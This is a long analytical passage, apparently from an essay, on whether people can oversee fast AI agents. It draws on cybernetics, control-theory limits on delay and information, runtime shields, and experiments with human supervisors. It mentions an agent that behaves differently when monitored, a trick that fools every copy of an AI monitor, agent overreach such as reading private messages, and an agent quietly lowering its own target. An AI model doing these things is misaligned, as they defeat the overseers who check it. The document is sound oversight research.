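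Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a similar example of a company that can easily answer one information request but not a thousand arriving together. They also extend variety to time. In 2014 the Swiss air force had aircraft with the necessary capabilities but operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and count only the second towards requisite variety. By this measure, Devitt's overseers who stop intervening because they fear the blame may have a full set of controls but no effective variety.

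In *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing AI agents in large companies, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) turn the law of requisite variety into a test. A person's variety, as multiplied by her tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They conclude that unaided human oversight of agents fails for structural reasons, however diligent the people are.

This condition is stricter than Ashby's law. An agent that can phrase a polite letter in a million ways has enormous variety, but if every version is harmless, an overseer doesn't need a million responses. The overseer only has to match the variety in disturbances that would push an important quantity out of bounds. To apply the test, a company would first have to decide which quantities are important, and it can't determine that by counting possible behaviours.

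### How command depends on regulation

An overseer who can't regulate twenty agents may still determine what they achieve if something else regulates them. Ashby makes this argument by adding a controller to his game, who sets the target that the regulator works to reach. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets any target she sets, whatever the disturbance. She can set 20 degrees by day and 17 at night and get both, in sunshine or snow. Without a regulator, she could still set targets, but the temperature would depend on the weather. Ashby concludes that achieving control may depend on achieving regulation.

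Command therefore depends on regulation when a person commands by setting targets. The regulator has to keep up with disturbances, while the person only has to update the targets when what she wants changes. The commander who sent an anti-tank drone over farmland had full authority to set its target, but nothing in the drone corrected for a harvester that arrived twenty minutes later.

Ashby argued from the law of requisite variety that Hitler's own power to regulate Germany was that of one man, although people commonly called his control total. He admitted that the claim still needed testing. If it is right, a dictator achieves more than one man could because thousands of officials regulate on his behalf, and he would lose that additional power if they stopped pursuing his targets.

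The British management theorist Stafford Beer built this layering into his viable system model. As Telukunta and colleagues describe it, each layer of an organisation absorbs as much variety as it can, and every working unit contains a small version of the full regulatory structure. For example, a branch manager deals with an absent clerk, and head office hears only if the branch can't open. This resembles dividing the homeostat's forty variables into small groups, since each unit can solve its own problems without disturbing the rest.

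A layered organisation can also lose bad news as each layer summarises it for the next. Beer therefore added an algedonic channel, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure, which carries severe alarms unfiltered past all the layers to someone with authority. At the refund company, a program could block odd payments by itself, report totals to a manager every hour, and call the finance director directly if losses passed $2,000.

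The channel shortens only part of the intervention time. Even if the refund overseer noticed the alarm instantly, she would need another 60 seconds to stop the agent, far longer than the company could tolerate. An automatic stop would have to contain the damage while she worked out what had happened. Frequent alarms would also give the director more than one person can handle, which is the problem the layers had solved.

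### What the good regulator theorem proves

A regulator needs enough responses, and it also has to give each one in the right situation. Conant and Ashby are famous for the claim that this requires a model of the system, but they prove a narrower claim than the one in their paper's title.

Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. The best regulator minimizes this entropy. Suppose that in one state of the system, such a regulator sometimes gives a response leading to outcome A and sometimes a response leading to outcome B. Making whichever outcome is more common overall more likely in that state would lower the entropy, so the regulator couldn't have been the best. All of the best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. One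 can keep a single response for each state and discard the others without any loss, which leaves a regulator whose response depends on the system's state by a fixed rule.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system. This is a weak sense of the word, because the rule may prescribe the same response in every state. If a half-open valve keeps the level of a tank steadiest in all conditions, a valve stuck half open counts as a model of the tank. They also acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, although these are needlessly complicated. The title's claim about every good regulator therefore holds only for the simplest ones, and a "model" in this sense need not be able to predict what the system will do next. The proof also takes the frequencies of the system's states as fixed, so the best rule may change if those frequencies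 change.

Later writers tend to repeat the stronger version. Telukunta and colleagues say that a good regulator must contain a model, and Chin and colleagues say that a decision-maker needs a good model to foresee the effects of its interventions. The 1970 proof doesn't establish this, though it may be sound engineering advice. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues claimed a result closer to the 1970 paper's title, for agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). They argue that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour must encode a predictive model of its environment, given certain assumptions about how well it performs and how much it can observe.

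### Control of what people care about

Chin and colleagues take the idea of regulation further and define control without referring to a thing that is controlled. Under their definition, a person or group is in control if it can set itself goals that it has a fair chance of reaching, and then reliably reach them. Results that come from luck don't count, and neither do results that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise.

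On this account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and replace those that fail. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop must have requisite variety. The goals of any subordinate people or systems must be compatible enough with the main goal wherever the two meet. For example, a delivery company can ignore a driver's wish to learn the guitar, but not a wish to steal the parcels.

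Control in this sense does not require command over every part. A shepherd and her dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. A delivery company leaves the steering to its drivers, and if one truck crashes, the company can send another and still deliver the goods. Control therefore always depends on who is meant to have it and which level of goal is being considered. Chin and colleagues conclude that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Humanity might also lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if fake evidence generated by AI overwhelmed the courts.

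This definition suits fast machines because it focuses on whether people can still get what they need after a program goes wrong, rather than on whether anyone can stop it in time. A hospital whose scheduling agent fails within a second still controls its patients' care if the staff can run the wards on paper for a week.

But the definition may count too much as control. A child whose parents buy whatever he asks for within reason can set goals, change them when he likes and reliably get what he wants, so he appears to meet the definition. Yet his parents can end the arrangement whenever they choose. People served by capable and obliging AI systems could be in the same position. Chin and colleagues could reply that nobody reliably achieves a goal that depends on someone else's continuing goodwill. But to make the achievement reliable, people would need either some hold over the AI or a way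 of managing without it, so control of the AI still matters where they can't manage without it.

### Bounded goals for agents

Homeostasis also suggests a different kind of goal for an AI agent. Designers often give agents something to maximise, such as sales or a score. Animals instead need to keep several quantities, such as blood temperature and body water, from getting too low or too high, and a surplus of one won't make up for a shortage of another.

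If a hospital tells an agent to keep between 40 and 60 boxes of a medicine in stock, the agent orders more at 35 boxes and does nothing at 50. An agent told to maximise the stock would keep ordering until it ran out of money, and the faster it worked, the sooner it would do harm. Bounded goals are therefore particularly useful to slow overseers, because an agent that has reached its target stops taking actions that somebody needs to check.

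However, the bounds limit the agent's goal but not the actions it takes to reach it. If it must maximize the chance of having 40 boxes, it might reserve every supplier's output or recount the stock every second. The hospital would need to bound the agent's spending and activity too, and the agent might then be unable to satisfy all the bounds at once during a shortage.

Wang and colleagues apply homeostasis to a different problem, goal drift. During a long task, an agent built on a language model accumulates notes, results and error messages, and its original instructions can lose their influence on what it does. In their design, a fast loop periodically puts the original task back into the text the agent is working from and checks whether the agent is close to breaking the task's limits. If violations persist, a slow loop revises the goal by reformulating it, dividing it up differently or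 asking a human overseer. The design helps keep the agent on its task, but that task might still be to maximise something.

Wang and colleagues' slow loop also differs from Ashby's because it changes the limits themselves. Ashby's homeostat kept its limits fixed and changed its own connections until the magnets returned within them. Under Wang and colleagues' design, a hospital agent that kept failing to hold 40 boxes might lower its target to 20, and its monitor would then detect nothing wrong. Asking the overseer avoids this, but it is only one of the options. The case for the design is an analogy with the laws of cybernetics, which can't establish how often an agent would revise its goals for the better.

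### Objections to control as regulation

A regulator can work perfectly for the person who set it and badly for everyone else. A landlord who fixes the heating at 16 degrees controls the temperature, but his tenants are cold. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus (2019) observes that Wiener's favourite fable, the sorcerer's apprentice, is told from a designer's viewpoint rather than a user's. He contrasts it with the story of Jessica, a fictional teenager. She can't afford security software and has no time to learn the free alternatives, so intruders have taken over her old laptop and record her through its camera. Computer security developed around the needs of armies and large organisations, and its tools suit people with far more money and expertise than she has.

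This shows that the account of control as regulation is incomplete, though it doesn't refute it, because the mathematics takes the acceptable outcomes as given. Adding sensors, for example, won't settle a disagreement between the landlord and his tenants over which outcomes are acceptable. Elkus quotes the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in 1973 that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good from which experts could derive limits on acceptable outcomes.

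People may also come to accept whatever the machine does. Elkus reports the political theorist Langdon Winner's darker view that people adopt a technology to improve their lives and end up arranging their lives to suit it. Users work around a fault in a program for so long that they forget it is a fault. In regulation terms, the error disappears because users have changed the target to match what the program does. Elkus sees a similar process in armed forces, where analysts argue that fighting increasingly happens at machine speed, so the only way to fight back is to delegate more to machines.

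Even well-chosen limits can apply to the wrong quantity. Conant and Ashby measure success by low entropy, so a heater that brings a room to exactly 45°C every time gets a perfect score of zero. In practice, people usually make this mistake by choosing something easy to measure. Chin and colleagues describe the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its human staff. Service on unusual cases later got much worse, and the company committed to hiring people again. The assistant lacked the variety that difficult cases required, and average response times couldn't show this.

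Two regulators can also produce a bad result together while each does what its owner intended. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. As a simplified example, suppose one program always charges 1 percent less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25 percent more than the first. The price then rises by about 24 percent each round, and a $50 book passes $23 million after 62 rounds. Both programs hold their chosen ratio steady throughout, but neither limits the price itself. A $500 cap in either program would have prevented the $23 million price.

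The hardest objection, from people who think control is command, is that a regulator keeps a total or an average within limits but nobody decides each particular act. This hardly matters for refunds, since one wrongly paid dollar is much like another. But suppose an armed force sets a limit on civilian deaths per month and builds a system that reliably stays below it. The system would still kill people whom nobody had considered, which Sparrow finds disrespectful. A better sensor or a lower limit would reduce the number of these deaths, but still nobody would have judged each case. Regulation can replace individual decisions where people care only about the quantity being regulated, but if each act needs its own justification, a person still has to judge it before the machine acts.

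## What mathematics says about a slow overseer

Losses in the refund example grew at a constant rate, but some faults grow faster and faster. For example, a program may copy a wrong address into other records, and more programs may then copy it from those. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has exact results about how late and how sparse the corrections to such a fault can be.

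### The delay limit

Suppose a deviation grows at a rate p in proportion to its size, so that it doubles every 0.69/p seconds. An overseer corrects it in proportion to what she saw τ seconds ago, with a strength k:

Rate of change = p × (deviation now) − k × (deviation τ seconds ago)

Without a delay, any correction strength k larger than the growth rate p stabilises the deviation, because the correction always outweighs the growth. With a delay, each correction fits an older and usually smaller deviation. If the overseer makes her corrections stronger to compensate, they continue after the deviation has gone, because she is still responding to old figures. The deviation then swings back and forth, further each time. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) shows that no value of k works once the delay τ reaches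 1/p.

An overseer with a 30-second delay can therefore control only deviations that take longer than about 21 seconds to double. A deviation that doubles every second grows about a billionfold before the overseer's first correction takes effect.

Even below the limit, she has less room for error when the deviation grows faster. If it doubles every 60 seconds, the formula that Kunisch and Rodrigues use allows her to set k between p and about 3.9p. If it doubles every 25 seconds, the range shrinks to between p and 1.3p. Corrections that weak remove the deviation slowly, and slightly stronger ones make it worse.

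The limit applies to a process that has to keep running while someone corrects it. The same overseer can't control a fault that doubles every 10 seconds, but if she can switch the machine off, the fault will grow only eightfold between when she first sees it and when the switch takes effect, which a company may be able to tolerate.

### What prediction adds and what it costs

The overseer can do better if she responds to where the deviation will be when her correction lands. She takes the latest figure, works out how much it will grow during the delay, and adds the effect of corrections she has already sent:

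Predicted deviation = e^(pτ) × (deviation now) + effect of corrections still on their way

If the prediction is exact, she can stabilise the deviation however long the delay is, but she still can't affect anything that happens before the first correction arrives. *Compensation of Input/Output Delays for Retarded Systems by Sequential Predictors* (2026) contrasts controllers that use predictions, which can handle long delays, with controllers that use only the latest measurement, which can handle only limited delays.

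But the factor e^(pτ) multiplies mistakes too. With a 30-second delay and a deviation that doubles every 25 seconds, an error in the latest figure becomes 2.3 times as large in the prediction. If the deviation doubles every second instead, a one-cent error grows to more than $10 million. The overseer also needs an accurate growth rate. Over 30 doublings, a rate that is 1 percent too high makes the forecast 23 percent too high.

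*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that no controller can reduce the worst-case amplification of measurement noise below e^(pτ), where p is the rate at which the system diverges without control and τ is the delay. The paper's example is a person balancing a stick on one hand, with a delay of about 0.3 seconds between seeing the stick move and moving the hand. A short stick falls over faster than a long one, which is why a pencil is much harder to balance than a broom. If the stick's weight is all at the top, the minimum amplification is about 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 6.5 for a 25-centimetre one.

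Where the person looks also matters. A point partway up the stick can seem still while the stick is moving. By Leong and Doyle's formula, watching the middle of the one-metre stick instead of the top raises the minimum amplification from 2.6 to about 15, even though the delay is the same. An overseer who watches a poor indicator may have a similar problem that faster reactions alone won't solve.

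Prediction is harder still if the system can change its behaviour without warning. Katsanikakis and Bekiaris-Liberis (2025), in *Input Delay Compensation for a Class of Switched Linear Systems*, study systems that switch between several modes at times the controller can't know beforehand. They average the predictions for the modes, and can guarantee stability only if the modes, and the corrections each mode needs, are similar enough.

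### Practical limits

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, warned his colleagues what these limits mean for real machines in his lecture *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989), later published in IEEE Control Systems Magazine (Stein, 2003). He begins with a result by Hendrik Bode about the ratio of a disturbance's effect with the controller to its effect without it. The controller helps at frequencies where this ratio is below 1. Bode showed that the logarithms of the ratios, added up over all frequencies, have a fixed total. The total is zero for a system that would be stable by itself, and for an unstable one it is positive and grows with p. A controller that suppresses slow disturbances must therefore amplify some faster ones.

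Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. In theory, the designer could spread the dirt thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. But real equipment responds predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, so all the dirt has to fit below it.

Stein's main example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some conditions its nose would swing away from level, with the error growing at a rate of 6 per second and so doubling about every 0.12 seconds. The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, because the fuselage bent at higher frequencies and the computers could not sample quickly enough. Stein calculated that even the best controller would amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75, too much to meet the usual military safety margins. Several design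 teams used software that hid this limit, and they realised only late in the project that no acceptable controller existed. The X-29 flew because the authorities relaxed the specification. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, but the X-29's was less than seven times.

He also points out that corrections have a maximum strength. Suppose wrong customer records cause further wrong records, so their number grows by 5 percent a minute, and the staff can repair at most 100 a minute. The staff can catch up only if there are fewer than 2,000 wrong records, because at 2,000 the fault adds 100 a minute, as many as they can repair. At 3,000, it adds 150 a minute and the backlog keeps growing. A controller that works perfectly on small errors may therefore fail completely on a large one.

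### How much information an overseer must supply

An overseer's corrections must also contain enough information. Suppose she knows only that the number of wrong records is somewhere between 0 and 100. After the number doubles, it could be anywhere from 0 to 200. The answer to one yes-or-no question, which is one bit, cuts the range back to a width of 100. One bit per doubling time therefore leaves her as uncertain as before, and she needs slightly more to handle new disturbances.

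In its simplest form, the data-rate theorem requires a controller to receive more than one bit per doubling time for each unstable mode, meaning each independent way the system can run away. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact version for a single deviation that is multiplied by *a* at each step. At every step, the controller must receive one of at least *M* possible messages, where *M* is one more than the whole-number part of *a*. A deviation that grows by half at each step therefore requires two possible messages, or one bit, and one that doubles requires three, or about 1.58 bits.

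Meeting the minimum keeps the deviation from growing without limit, but it may still be large. If the deviation grows by half at each step and new disturbances are at most 1 unit, one bit per step can keep it within 4 units. If it grows by 90 percent at each step, the smallest limit one bit per step can guarantee is 20 units.

Kostina and colleagues also show how a controller with so little information can recover from a rare large shock. Most of its messages give only the sign of the deviation, but occasionally one indicates whether the deviation is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the deviation. An overseer might likewise use part of her limited attention to check that her overall understanding of the system is still right.

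The biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated, from tasks such as typing, that people act on about 10 bits of information a second. Other scientists dispute the figure, partly because it leaves out the constant unconscious adjustments people make to stand or walk. That omission matters less for an overseer, who mostly makes deliberate choices.

If the estimate is right, information is rarely the limit when a person supervises one process. A deviation that doubles every 25 seconds needs slightly more than 0.04 bits a second. The overseer with a 30-second delay could supply enough information for nearly 250 of these, but she would lose control of even one that doubled every 20 seconds. Information becomes the limit when there are many processes. The overseer of the 20 agents supplied 0.6 bits a second, which is enough for only 14 deviations that double every 25 seconds.

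Counting the bits in her commands can underestimate what she contributes, because the timing of a command is informative too. If she has agreed to send a message only when the deviation reaches 100, the receiver knows that the deviation is below 100 until the message arrives. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016) describes how a controller can use timing to manage with a lower bit rate than the data-rate theorem requires. In the clearest case, one bit per message is enough if messages arrive without delay. A person whose response takes anywhere from 10 seconds to a minute would lose much of this advantage.

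Wang and colleagues apply a similar limit on information to AI agents. But calculating a number from the data-rate theorem requires a growth rate, and an agent that edits files, sends emails and runs code doesn't have a single one.

### Disabling an earlier event

Delay and data rates matter less if a machine can't reach the harmful state at all. In the 1980s, the engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out what a supervisor can enforce on a system that changes through separate events, such as "payment sent" or "door opened". Their supervisor can disable some of these events but not others. A rule specifies which sequences of events are permitted, and the supervisor can enforce it exactly only if the rule meets a condition called controllability:

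If an event that nobody can disable could follow a permitted sequence, the longer sequence must be permitted too.

When a rule fails this test, the supervisor has to disable an earlier event. Suppose a company wants to keep money from reaching unverified accounts. A manager approves a batch of payments, a program sends it to the bank a millisecond later, and the bank pays it out. Nobody at the company can disable the bank's payment or act within the millisecond before the program sends the batch. The approval is the last event the company can disable, so the supervisor must disable it until someone has verified every account in the batch.

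One overseer may be able to disable an event that another cannot. If the bank holds payments for two minutes, an overseer who needs 90 seconds can cancel a bad one, so it is safe to approve a batch before anyone has verified it. If the hold is one minute, she cannot, and someone has to verify the batch before it is approved. A faster system therefore requires people to exercise control earlier, often when they know less about what will happen.

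Ramadge and Wonham also proved that the behavior a rule allows always has a largest subset that a supervisor can enforce, so the supervisor never has to forbid more than necessary. That subset may be very small. If almost anything an agent does on the open internet could lead to an unacceptable event that nobody can stop, the only enforceable rule may be to keep the agent off the internet.

### Safe sets and switching in time

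For a system that changes smoothly, engineers use a safe set instead of a list of permitted sequences. A state belongs to the safe set if some response will keep the system within the set whatever disturbance occurs next. To find the set, engineers start with all the acceptable states and remove those from which a disturbance could force the system out. Removing these states can make others unsafe, because their only good responses led to a removed state, so engineers repeat the process until no more states need removing.

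A car heading towards a wall 20 metres away at 100 kilometres an hour is still in an acceptable state, since it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no driver or computer could stop it in time.

Run-time assurance uses this idea to make an untrusted controller safe. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches to a simpler one, which engineers understand well enough to trust, while recovery is still possible. The engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller except how much damage it could do before the switch is complete. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft works on a similar principle.

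In the customer records example, the trusted controller has to freeze the agent while there are still fewer than 2,000 wrong records, because the staff can't recover from more. Suppose the agent could create up to 200 new wrong records a minute, on top of the 5 percent growth. The monitor counts once a minute and the freeze takes two minutes, so the agent could keep running for up to three minutes after the number of wrong records reaches the level that triggers the freeze.

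Largest safe count = (2,000 − 647) ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1,160

Here 647 is the number of wrong records the agent's new errors could produce in three minutes, and 1.162 is the factor by which the existing ones would multiply. The monitor must therefore freeze the agent by the time it counts 1,160 wrong records, although that looks well below the danger point.

If the freeze depended on a person who needed ten minutes to act, no count would be low enough. The agent could go from no wrong records to nearly 2,600 in that time, so the switch itself has to be automatic.

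That makes the switch critical, since nobody can step in if it fails. Engineers often install several copies and follow the majority. Stein notes that this takes three copies to survive one failure and five to survive two. But extra copies don't help against a design error, which makes every copy fail in the same way. The X-29 therefore carried three digital channels and three backups that used simpler control laws and different electronics. By the same reasoning, five copies of one AI monitor would provide little protection against a trick that fools all of them.

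### Shields for learning systems and language-model agents

In 2017 and 2018, Bettina Könighofer, Mohammed Alshiekh and their colleagues applied these ideas to programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program may need to make mistakes to learn, which is unacceptable if one of them is a crash. Their method adds a shield, a separate program that engineers derive beforehand from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either limits the learner to a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Even an untrained learner will then follow the rule, as long as the model includes everything the environment might do.

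Agents built on language models are harder to shield because their actions vary so much. But they usually act through a runtime, software that carries out their requests to use tools and can inspect each request first. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) examines when a runtime can guarantee that an agent stays in a safe set. In the paper's model, the agent proposes an action, the runtime accepts, changes, delays or cancels it, and then an unpredictable disturbance occurs. To guarantee safety, the runtime needs a safe response to every possible proposal.

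A runtime that oversees an agent may not have enough information to identify its situation, so its response must be safe in every situation that fits what it can observe. Suppose an agent asks to delete some old files on a server whose disk is nearly full. If a backup exists, the runtime must allow the deletion, or the server will crash. If there is no backup, it must refuse and move the files to another disk. It can do this only when that disk is online, which is never the case while a backup is running. If the runtime can't distinguish the two situations, it has no response that is safe in both.

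The proposal itself may resolve this. If the agent only asks to delete files once it has confirmed that a backup exists, the request shows that deletion is safe. Zhong and Zhu prove that seeing the proposal first can make a guarantee possible when it otherwise wouldn't be.

Zhong and Zhu also prove that a simplification many designers would consider cautious can destroy a guarantee. A designer might list every proposal the agent could make in a given state of the server, ignoring the history that led to each one. The list would be complete, but the runtime would then have to guard against combinations of history and proposal that never occur, such as a request to delete files when the agent has found no backup. In one of their constructions, with only two histories and two proposals, this simplification leaves the safe set empty.

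In tests with real language models, the researchers removed some of the runtime's observations, restricted what it could do, or stopped it from verifying the effects of actions. The failures their theory predicts then appeared. They distinguish verification from acknowledgement. For example, a database's reply that it has received an update doesn't show whether the update was correct.

Safety in this sense doesn't guarantee that the agent gets anything done. A runtime could stay in the safe set forever by refusing every request, so Zhong and Zhu require a separate proof that the agent will finish its task.

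### What the results assume

The guarantees all depend on a model of what can happen next. Engineers can measure the growth rate for an aircraft in a wind tunnel and check it in flight, but for a general-purpose agent it depends on what the agent is connected to. A wrong line of code may do nothing for months on one computer and spread to thousands of machines within minutes on another. The agent can also move from summarising documents to running commands within one task, like a system that switches modes without warning. Katsanikakis and Bekiaris-Liberis could guarantee stability only when the modes were similar, and summarising documents is not similar to running commands.

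The worst-case methods don't require anyone to predict what the agent will choose, but someone still has to list what it could choose and what might follow. A language model can write a new program that combines permitted tools in a way nobody listed. In the server example, the guarantee also depended on the agent never asking to delete files before it had checked for a backup, so an agent that usually checks but sometimes forgets would break the guarantee.

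A controller also has to know or infer the system's state. Kunisch and Rodrigues use an observer, a program that estimates the full state from a few sensors by comparing their readings with a model's predictions. If the model is good, the estimate converges on the true state. An AI agent's log may list every command, but it won't necessarily show whether a customer believed a false statement in an email. An agent that behaved differently when it detected monitoring would make the problem worse, because the measurements would be misleading in exactly the cases that matter.

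Finally, the safe set has to exclude what people actually want to avoid. "Never spend more than $5,000" is easy to write as a mathematical condition, and a bank can enforce it. "Never mislead a customer" is hard to write that way because whether a statement misleads someone depends on what she already believes. One could train another AI model to judge this, but its judgement would be an estimate, so a proof that relied on it would be only as reliable as the estimate.

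The results are therefore most useful for setting limits on a system's connections to the world, such as its money, its files and the computers it can contact. Engineers can often describe those connections precisely even if they don't understand the model that uses them. The same limit works however capable the agent is, provided that the agent has no other way to cause the harm.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

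The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes this proviso will eventually fail. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, and that every form of control sacrifices some safety or some control. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He also argues that researchers have been trying to solve the control problem without first showing that it can be solved, which he considers poor practice in computer science.

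Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops when it can do so safely. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to one. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for him. He argues that the first car is dangerous, the last is not under the passenger's control, and the other two are compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

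His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys the order, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This proves that no machine can follow every possible order. But the argument doesn't depend on intelligence or speed, and would apply equally to a clerk or a very simple robot. It also doesn't affect an overseer who needs only a few orders. A machine that accepts "stop", "slow down" and "continue" can follow all three, and it can ignore "Disobey!" without becoming more dangerous.

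Yampolskiy also cites established limits from control theory, including that some systems are uncontrollable, meaning that no signal can move them into certain states. But overseers usually want to keep a system out of bad states, which is a different task. A heater can't cool a room to 5°C in July, but it can keep the pipes from freezing in January, which may be all its owner wants. Yampolskiy also claims that people must be able to model a superintelligence to control it. This relies on the strong reading of the good regulator theorem, and Conant and Ashby did not prove that reading.

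A more general problem is that a task can be impossible in the worst case but possible in easier ones. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but it's easy to tell that a program that counts to ten will. Yampolskiy accepts something close to this. He says a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, leaves other easy and average cases to future work, and allows that a system with limited autonomy could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. His argument therefore gives no reason to think the company can't control its refund agent.

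The argument is harder to dismiss for the systems he has in mind. He holds that safety cannot be partial when the possible harm is human extinction, so even a small chance of failure is unacceptable. None of the methods above can reduce that chance to zero, because each depends on a model that might be wrong. A superintelligent system with wide access to the world would also be unusually good at finding whatever its overseers had left out of the model. This is a strong reason not to rely on a proof of safety for such a system, but it does not prove that control is impossible.

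## Experiments with people supervising fast machines

Control theory describes an overseer by her delay and the information she can supply. Experiments can measure both in real people. They can also test the formulas' assumption that an overseer notices when something is wrong.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about automated industrial plants, gave researchers a pessimistic hypothesis to test. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators. They also ask an operator to check that the machine is working, although they installed it because it does the job better. If the machine decides faster than the operator can and uses more data, the operator can't repeat its reasoning in time to check it. Bainbridge concluded that this task is impossible. She called such problems ironies, which *The ironies of human factors* (2025)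 defines as solutions that expand a problem instead of solving it.

An overseer can fail at three points. She may not notice that anything is wrong, she may notice something but misunderstand it, or she may understand it and still act too late or do the wrong thing. Noticing, understanding and acting all take up intervention time, but failures at each point need different remedies. For example, an alarm may help her notice a fault but doesn't help her understand it.

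### Noticing without a warning

According to the summary *Ironies of automation* (2020), Bainbridge held that people can't watch for rare abnormalities for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, for instance, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour to keep the level normal. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall.

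The half-hour figure fits the best-known experiment on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, which is a problem for anyone guarding against a catastrophe, but they still caught most of them.

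People can also miss a fault because they rely on a machine to alert them. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Some students with the aid also followed its advice when the gauges showed it was wrong.

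This complicates Bainbridge's remedy. An alarm spares people from watching a dial for hours, but they may then take its silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Taking back control

Studies of automated cars mostly measure how long a driver needs to resume control after the car asks her to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator, in situations with no emergency. The drivers either monitored the automation or read a magazine until the car asked them to take over. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

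Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, many of them with urgent scenarios, and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated car. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they heard or felt the warning instead of only seeing it, and when they had practised a takeover earlier in the same experiment. They were slower if they had been looking at another task or holding a device.

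At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and nearly 800 metres in 26. If a system gave drivers only the average time to take over, many would not have control when they needed it. The slowest drivers may have been able to respond faster, since nobody had asked them to hurry. But a system that can request a takeover early has to allow time for drivers who finish what they are reading before they respond.

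These results show that people can act quickly when a machine has already detected the need to act. They show less about how quickly people understand the situation, since a driver can have both hands on the wheel before she has worked out why the car signaled her to take over.

### Approving every action or only the exceptions

A person overseeing several machines can't take over all of them at once, so researchers have compared ways of dividing decisions between people and automation. Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) had 12 people search for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The study compared manual control with two kinds of automation. In management by consent, the automation proposed an action and waited for approval, while in management by exception it went ahead unless the operator stopped it. The automation's advice was always right for half of the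 participants and right 95 percent of the time for the other half, but they weren't told which they had. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over management by exception and manual control.

A later simulation, in which one operator managed four armed drones under time pressure, had more mixed results. Management by exception performed best on several measures but also led to more attacks on friendly forces. Whether it was the better arrangement depends on how many missed targets one would accept to avoid one such attack, which can't be determined from average performance.

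In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) made a similar comparison with AI agents. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a language model referred to them. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

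| Arrangement | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Approve only what a model refers | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Set rules beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Approving everything caught the most overreach and took the longest. Its lead over the rules is statistically reliable, but Yan did not test whether its lead over approval by exception is too, and a gap of six percentage points between groups this small could be chance. In approval by exception, the model also referred all seven cases of overreach. If it had missed two, and people had blocked the same share of the rest, that method would have stopped only about 38 percent.

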